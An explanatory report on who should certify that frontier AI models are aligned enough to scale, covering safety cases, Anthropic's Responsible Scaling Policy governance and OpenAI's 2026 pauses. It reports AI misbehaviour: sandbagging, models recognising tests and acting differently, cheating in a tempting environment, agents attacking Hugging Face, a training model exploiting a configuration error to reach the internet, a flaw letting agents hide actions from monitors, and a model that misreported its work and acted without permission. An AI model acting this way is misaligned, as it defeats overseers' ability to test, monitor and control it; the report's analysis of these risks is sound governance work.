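# Who certifies that frontier AI is aligned well enough to scale further

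## What is being certified, and who could do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, repeatedly face scaling decisions: whether to start or continue training a more capable model, and whether to expand the use of an existing one by their staff or the public. Some proposals for pacing AI development would make these decisions depend on alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Under such a rule, a company may not take the next step until someone, the certifier, has judged the current model aligned enough for it. This judgement is a matter of degree and still rests on weak evidence, so it matters a great deal who the certifier is.

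### A gate between one model and the next

Suppose a developer has a finished model, A, and wants to train a successor, B. Its engineers already use A to write software and expect it to write much of the code for B. A verification gate is a point at which work may not proceed until someone judges that a stated condition holds. Here the condition might be that A deceives users, sabotages tasks or oversteps its instructions too rarely to make its help with B unsafe. Someone tests A and collects records of its behavior inside the company, and the certifier reads the results. If the certifier finds that the condition holds, the developer starts training B. Otherwise the developer retrains A, restricts what A may access, or waits.

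In August 2026 OpenAI imposed something close to this on itself, a month after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI said it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

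Evidence of this kind needs an argument to connect it to the decision, and engineers have a standard form for such arguments, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, and OpenAI has since adopted them for its own models. The main claim in a safety case for model A might be that engineers can use A to build model B without an unacceptable risk of sabotage. Smaller claims would support it: A did not sabotage anything in tests, the tests were close enough to real work to count, and the company would notice if A attempted sabotage. Each smaller claim then gets its own evidence. This layout lets a certifier go straight to the weakest claim, which for present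 models is usually that the tests resemble real work.

### Four powers

Running a gate takes four powers: setting the standard, producing the evidence, judging the evidence and enforcing the result. A single organization doesn't have to hold all four, although OpenAI did for its own training run in August.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates setting safety standards, giving regulators a view into development, and securing compliance. It describes industry self-regulation as a useful first step but probably an insufficient one, and considers remedies that include a supervisory authority with power to punish violations and a licence for deploying, perhaps even for developing, a frontier model. For alignment, it helps to also separate gathering evidence from deciding whether that evidence is enough, because different people already do these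 two jobs.

| Power | What it means for models A and B | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Writing down how well A must behave before training of B starts | A legislature, a regulator, a standards body, the developer |
| Producing the evidence | Testing A and collecting records of its use | The developer's staff, outside evaluators, a government institute |
| Judging the evidence | Deciding whether the evidence meets the standard | The developer's board, an auditor, a regulator, an international panel |
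| Enforcing the result | Stopping the training of B if the answer is no | The developer's management, a licensing agency, a court |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provided evidence by testing a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic made the decision to release the model. Evaluators have also begun to write standards, at least for their own working conditions. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a list of minimum conditions called AEF-1, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The same report describes a document that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, promising to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The promise lets outsiders help produce the evidence and perhaps judge it, but gives no public body the power to enforce anything.

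The distinctions matter because a body can look powerful while holding only one of the four. An evaluator who writes a damning report on A but cannot stop the training of B is not a certifier. A regulator who can stop the training but sees only the developer's own test results has to decide on evidence the developer selected. This second situation is close to the current one, since much of the safety testing still takes place inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026.

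### Three places for a gate

A gate can stand before training, before internal use or before public release. Developers already treat these as different moments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, for internal deployment and for external deployment, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that call for evaluation during training as well as before and after deployment. (METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models.)

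Public release is the familiar point at which to require certification, since that is when regulators of most other products step in. On its own, a requirement at release does little to slow scaling. A developer barred from releasing model A can still use it internally to build a more capable model B without ever obtaining certification.

Internal use also carries its own risk, because a model working as a research assistant inside a frontier laboratory could sabotage safety research and so make later models riskier too. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built the tests in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* around this risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long tasks exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring,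 and then partly restored access. But Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a complaint by the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have repeatedly left internal safeguards undeployed.

The gate before training comes first. B doesn't exist yet, so a certifier has to judge A, the training plan and any smaller trial runs the developer has made, and extrapolate from them to B. The gate before internal use is the first at which anyone can examine B, and the last before B starts to contribute to its own successor. Outside testers mostly arrive after both gates. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

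### Why alignment is harder to certify than a capability

A dangerous capability is something harmful a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. If a model breaks into one during a test, it has the capability. A failure is weaker evidence, because the tester may have prompted the model badly or the model may have held back. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in an assessment. A tester who suspects this can still give the model better tools, more attempts or extra training and see how far it gets.

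Alignment concerns what a model tends to do, across every situation it will meet, when no one is trying to elicit a particular behavior. A tester who does try may change the behavior being measured. Souly and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they used one model to stage scenarios for another. When the staging model was instructed to find misalignment, it sometimes recast a harmless task as a troubling one. After they removed those instructions, the refusal rate rose slightly for one Claude model and fell for another.

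Evaluators acknowledged these limits in 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that every step from a single model to a system of many agents adds more sources of variance. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs an industry group of evaluators, said it was hard to tell at any given moment whether the evaluations suffice. All three still think the tests have some value. Stosz counts them among the best evidence the industry has, and Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of some long-term goal.

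The second difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

The case study by Souly and colleagues shows the limits of even careful testing. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated research jobs that offered chances for sabotage, and they found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few runs, but people who read a sample of these judged every run in the sample a false alarm. The team also tried to make the simulation realistic. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could barely distinguish it from real work at the institute, and the best model was right 62% of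 the time. The models could tell the difference on the sabotage tasks, however. This may be unavoidable, because the situations that matter most for safety are high-stakes ones in which models do not yet work, so a model placed in one has good reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues conclude that they might not catch a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of getting away with it. They tested models from 2025 and expect later ones to recognize such scenarios more easily.

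Models that recognise a test sometimes behave better in it and sometimes worse. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments in which Apollo Research and OpenAI removed a model's awareness of being tested, and misbehaviour rose; Anthropic got a similar result by suppressing the related activity inside one of its models. Hsu and Arnesen found the reverse at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026): all six models they studied did worse in a safety test than in comparable real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. The test measured whether a coding agent heeds warnings, and the gap ran from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Results depended on the model's guess about the test's purpose. Runs in which it guessed correctly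 succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious planted instructions, presumably because a model that takes a warning for a trick has a reason to ignore it. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results far in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the sample of six models was small.

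A small experiment on a newer model fits this pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. When the author added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author spent a couple of days on one artificial setting and calls the work very tentative. For a certifier, the two results together are worse than either alone, because test scores may err in both directions, leading to wrongful approval of an unsafe system or wrongful delay of a safe one.

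The problem also seems to grow with each generation, so a certifier cannot simply reuse last year's tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods (fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits), and Infobae relays its warning that a setting realistic enough for one generation may look artificial to the next. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier.

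*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states the worry formally. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will act like an aligned model during tests, so no finite set of test results can distinguish the two. Any systematic difference in style between tests and real use can serve as a sign. How much this matters in practice depends on how reliably the model detects tests. If it mistakes a test for real use 1% of the time, independently in each test, and misbehaves whenever it does, it has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests (0.99 to the power of 100) and under a 1% chance of passing 500. More testing therefore helps if the model's mistakes are independent, but if every test carries the same telltale sign, 500 tests provide little more evidence than one.

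*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case, from a document by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because its outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. Work can still go ahead after such a refusal if the rules allow it unless someone objects, but not if they require a positive finding first, even though the model may be safe.

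### Four candidates and five yardsticks

Four kinds of body could act as certifier. The developer could certify its own model, which is known as self-certification. Independent experts could do it as nonprofit evaluators, government-licensed private auditors or a panel convened by a public body. A national regulator could do it under statute. An international body could do it under an agreement between states, certifying either individual models or each state's oversight of its own developers.

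This report compares possible certifiers on five criteria. The first is expertise, the ability to understand a model and its tests well enough to find the flaw in a safety case. Expertise depends on access as much as on knowledge. For example, Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, so they could infer little from the fact that GPT-5 never mentioned testing.

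A certifier is independent if nobody who gains from the answer controls its money, its access or its staff's careers. Independence is also a matter of degree. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, though it takes no other payment from them.

Speed means reaching a sound judgement before it is out of date. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra but got four. The AEF-1 conditions say that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A certifier may miss problems by working at the developer's pace, but taking as long as the science needs may delay a great deal of harmless work.

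Resistance to capture is a body's ability to stay independent over time, so a body that is independent when it is founded can still score badly on it. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on the companies for information, hope to work for them later, or come to see problems as the companies see them.

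The last yardstick is how far a standard limits the discretion of whoever applies it. "Adequately aligned" leaves nearly all the judgment to the certifier, who therefore gets much of the power to set the standard as well. A numerical limit, such as one sabotage attempt in 10,000 tasks, leaves much less discretion, but it is only as good as the measurement behind it. Gaps of 10 to 37 points between tests and real use would be far too large to show whether a model met that limit. The rule for which models need certification can also be vague. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a regulator to use.

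## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its internal overseers

Anthropic certifies its own models under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first version appeared in September 2023, and other developers soon adopted similar frameworks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic may go ahead. The board of directors and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, usually learn of the decision afterward.

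### Who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the procedure for the central document, the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may train or release as a result. The board and the Trust have a say over the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", an argument about what competitors are doing.

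| | Ordinary Risk Report | Report that relies on marginal risk | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff experts | Draft it | Draft it | No set role |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | Decide, subject to approval | Propose it |
| Board | Hears afterwards | Must approve | Approves it |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Hears afterwards | Must approve | Gives its view |

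The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual training and release decisions, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. This is a lot of power for one employee, though it has some limits. Staff can complain anonymously or to an executive who does not report to the Officer, and complaints about the Officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its judgements were sound.

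Anthropic may start using a new model internally without first covering it in a Risk Report, and review that decision in the next report. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic could therefore spend a month using a new model to help build its successor before the public sees any assessment of the new model.

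### What the Trust can do to the board

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its public mission from commercial pressure. Under the terms Anthropic announced in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust's main power is over the board. It can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

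A board majority could in principle replace a chief executive who ignored a safety warning. But this is a slow and drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model, and the directors must weigh shareholders' interests as well as the mission. The founders and shareholders can also dissolve the Trust, but only if all seven co-founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders back them, so any one founder could block it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that, in a fight over whether to hold a model back for more tests, founders and employees could ally to neutralise the Trust's control.

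Such a fight is easier to imagine because Amodei, one of the two people who decide whether to hold a model back, has a fortune tied to Anthropic's share price. The company listed its shares in November 2026, and each co-founder, including Amodei, now holds a stake worth more than $20 billion.

### From set safeguards to a "strong argument"

The early versions of the policy consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic named dangerous levels of capability in advance and matched them with AI Safety Levels, which were sets of security measures and restrictions on use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the structure of the October 2024 version. The company had to show that a model was well below the next capability threshold, or else treat it as having crossed that threshold and adopt stricter safeguards. If a model in training became capable enough to need security that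 Anthropic did not yet have, the company promised to pause training until that security was ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions then too, but they had to tell the board and the Trust before proceeding.

By 2025 the policy also required something close to a certificate of alignment. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than the company would like.

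Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain that Anthropic replaced two thresholds for automated research with a single one at about the level of the higher, and no longer promised an affirmative case. Anthropic did publish a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports may include some of what an affirmative case would have covered.

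The larger change in version 3.0 was to split the policy in two. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections whatever other companies do. For more capable models, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety, but does not promise to meet that standard alone. When it released the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. The ambiguity arose in biology, for example, where models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

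Anthropic's pledge to pause is now much narrower. It commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against less careful competitors, which is Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* says more bluntly that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Version 3.1 clarified in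 April that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit.

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version of the policy widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, which is partly why the change worried them less than it worried others.

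### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's models add to what other developers' models already create. Suppose competitors' models create a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and releasing a new model would raise it to 5.2%. The absolute risk is then 5.2%, and the new model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. A developer might call the absolute risk unacceptable and still release the model because its marginal risk is small.

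The policy lets Anthropic rely partly on marginal risk to go ahead even if it judges that the risk from the industry as a whole is high. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

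The weak point is that the policy doesn't say who decides whether the role was major. That decision presumably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy. If the Officer and the chief executive read the evidence optimistically and find that the absolute risk is low, they don't need the marginal-risk argument, and the decision to proceed stays with them. If they read the evidence more pessimistically, that decision may pass to the board and the Trust.

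The old policy had a similar problem. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Asking the board for approval is much less disruptive than stopping work, so the incentive to slant the evidence is probably weaker now.

### The words in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's determination in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies heavily on qualitative estimates of risk. The section on misalignment mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2". Anthropic concludes that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is "low", and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Much depends on that second estimate, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such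 hidden misalignment did exist.

Anthropic supports that phrase with four arguments, each more hesitant than the conclusion. It considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and reaches the same judgment from its alignment assessment of the current ones. It considers hidden misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, and again based on how it trained the current models.

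As with repeated tests, several modest arguments add up to a strong one only if they are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each argument alone would lower the probability from 50% to one of those figures. Four independent arguments would together lower it to about 2%. If all four drew on the same evidence, it would stay near 20%. The actual figure is probably in between. For instance, experience with earlier models presumably comes in part from earlier alignment assessments, and models that recognise tests could have fooled those too. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

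The RSP does not assign probabilities to risk ratings such as "low". Anthropic's experts propose the ratings, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether they are good enough. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent.

The threshold for automated research looks more exact. Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. If computing power and algorithms together normally yield a ninefold improvement in a year, a doubled rate would yield an 81-fold improvement (9 times 9). But it must also be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially" due to automation, and both words leave room for judgement. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up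 research dramatically while other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged, on the grounds that the two effects could keep cancelling out. This threshold determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when the promises to delay apply.

### Outside review and the change of April 2026

Version 3.2, from 29 April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects. It also requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. Without a request from the Trust, a full external review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

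The Trust's approval makes it harder for Anthropic to pick friendly critics. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and they should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar firms. They see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements. But the report ordinarily goes to the board and the Trust after the chief executive and the Officer have decided. Reviewers receive it within a week of that submission and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust conduct theirs. Even then, reviewers could embarrass Anthropic but not stop it, and the same is true of the evaluators it has since embedded in the company.

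### Rewriting the standard

The most serious criticism of this arrangement is that Anthropic can change the standard it has to meet. The chief executive and the Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company broke promises others had relied on, though he credits it with admitting the change in advance. In a second post, he calls the new version a plan rather than a set of commitments. Since Anthropic can alter the plan at any time, he thinks everything depends on trust. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework".

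The policy's history gives the critics a fair amount of evidence. Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. In May 2025, the same month it first put its security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude employees with privileged access to its systems, because it thought these insiders added little to the relevant risks. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought the shorter interval rushed its testers. An outside certifier might well have accepted both explanations, but Anthropic did not need approval from anyone outside the company.

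Some revisions strengthened oversight instead, such as the one giving the Trust new power over reviewers. The July 2026 version requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but it lets the company show the full text to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by November, so 200 would be under 4% of staff.

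Anthropic also assesses its own progress on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public but non-binding goals introduced with version 3.0. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company declared one of these goals complete in October 2026. The goal was to build an internal method that found ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounty programme. This at least gave the company an external benchmark, which a judgement of "low risk" lacks.

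As an easy improvement, Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before the release of any model above a certain capability level. This would end the odd arrangement in which the board votes only when the two officials rely on marginal risk. It would not give the decision to anyone outside Anthropic.

### Would one company's pause reduce the risk?

Anthropic replies to the critics that a stricter promise might not make anyone safer. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

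The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on the kind of risk. Someone who wants help with a weapon can turn to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so withholding the best-guarded one may achieve little. But each company's model can be misaligned independently of the others. Suppose four developers each have a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 7.8%, and it falls to about 5.9% if one developer holds its model back. Anthropic's argument is therefore weakest for misalignment, the risk an alignment gate is supposed to address. This calculation leaves out indirect effects. Competitors might speed up to take the lead, or miss out on safety techniques that the pausing company would have developed. They might also slow down in response. These effects could easily be larger than the direct one, and there is little evidence on whether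 they would raise or lower the total risk.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with research on their successors. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and may extend the delay if it is unhappy with their progress. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

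So a leading developer can slow down alone, at least briefly, without an immediate market penalty. But six weeks is far short of an open-ended pause, and smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. It is too early to know whether competitors will slow down or use the time to catch up. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no particular safety problem had caused it. The delay was his voluntary decision as chief executive.

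In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still regards a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also wants regulators to have the power to halt the training or deployment of models that fail safety requirements. This follows naturally from the collective-action argument, which explains why Anthropic won't bind itself alone but gives no reason to let the company judge its own models once its competitors are bound too. In its own policy, Anthropic likewise recommends that third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

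## OpenAI's decisions to pause, release and withhold models in 2026

OpenAI also certifies its own models, but a committee of the nonprofit board above the company has formal power to halt any release, a check that Anthropic lacks. In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, released a model it had rated at its highest level of cyber capability, and shelved that model's successor. It announced all four as the company's own decisions, and press accounts attribute none of them to the committee.

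### Who can stop a training run or a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, reduced the capability levels to two. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

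Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. Company leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, so the group can't stop anything itself. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, advised OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group.

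The board's role goes back to the first framework, which let it overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman, if it thought the risks too high (SiliconANGLE, *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments*, 2023). In 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, writes that the committee "supposedly" kept an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. That right should also cover training runs, though the group's example is a release.

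| | Training run | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Recommends safeguards |
| Company leadership | Can stop it | Can stop it |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can probably stop it | Can stop it |
| Senior reviewers of a run's safety documents, under guidelines of September 2026 | Each can veto it | No veto under these guidelines |

The Preparedness Framework is company policy, so OpenAI can presumably change much of it without asking a regulator. OpenAI wrote a separate document in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its duties under Californian and EU law. That document relies on legal thresholds of computing power.

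### The August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Agents running on the company's experimental models had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, but Astra was not involved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

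Eleven days later OpenAI announced a wider pause. It was holding back its largest planned run and had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack and the evidence about Astra as the main reasons, and adds that rapid progress in the company's own research had made better safeguards more urgent. OpenAI planned to use smaller-scale training to gather the evidence of alignment it needed before starting the large run.

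According to Help Net Security, OpenAI also told its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity when monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The larger decisions, by contrast, depend on how leadership judges the evidence.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes it described were stricter, with safeguards earlier in development. But OpenAI was revising its standard just as a model reached its highest level, and like Anthropic, it didn't need anyone outside the company to approve the revision.

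### Releasing a model at the Critical level

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. The framework allowed this because a Critical rating determines which safeguards a model needs and doesn't forbid its release. The release therefore depended on whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the company has a great deal of discretion in judging that.

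OpenAI justified releasing Astra in its *Safety overview* (2026) by saying that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. The standard version refuses the more advanced cybersecurity tasks, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that at first only a group of testers could use the model for such work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had tested its safeguards retrospectively and believed that those already protecting its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the experimental models had weaker protection than the public products, which is a good reason to require a safety check before internal use. The result is weaker support for releasing Astra, because passing a test built around a known attack is little evidence of protection against attacks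 nobody has thought of.

OpenAI had also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment. These evaluators could add evidence, but OpenAI kept control of the rating and the deployment decision. The Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually full disclosure but objects that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold and the scale, and made the assessment itself. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's "Critical" rating matches any other developer's rating.

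OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. Most of the public argument for release concerned how people might misuse Astra, but a certifier of alignment would mainly assess what Astra might do without being asked.

### The second pause and its end

On 16 September OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training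 with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the breach to 2 September, but training resumed on 1 October, so an 11-day halt fits the later date.

OpenAI justified the restart on security grounds. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had barred internet access during frontier training, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. These measures make a misaligned model less dangerous while it trains, but they don't make it better aligned.

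The evidence also came largely from OpenAI itself. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

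### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

During the second pause OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from those whose training it had halted. This was the only one of the four decisions for which the main stated reason was a model's own poor alignment results. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. First, it was more deceptive and not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Second, it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

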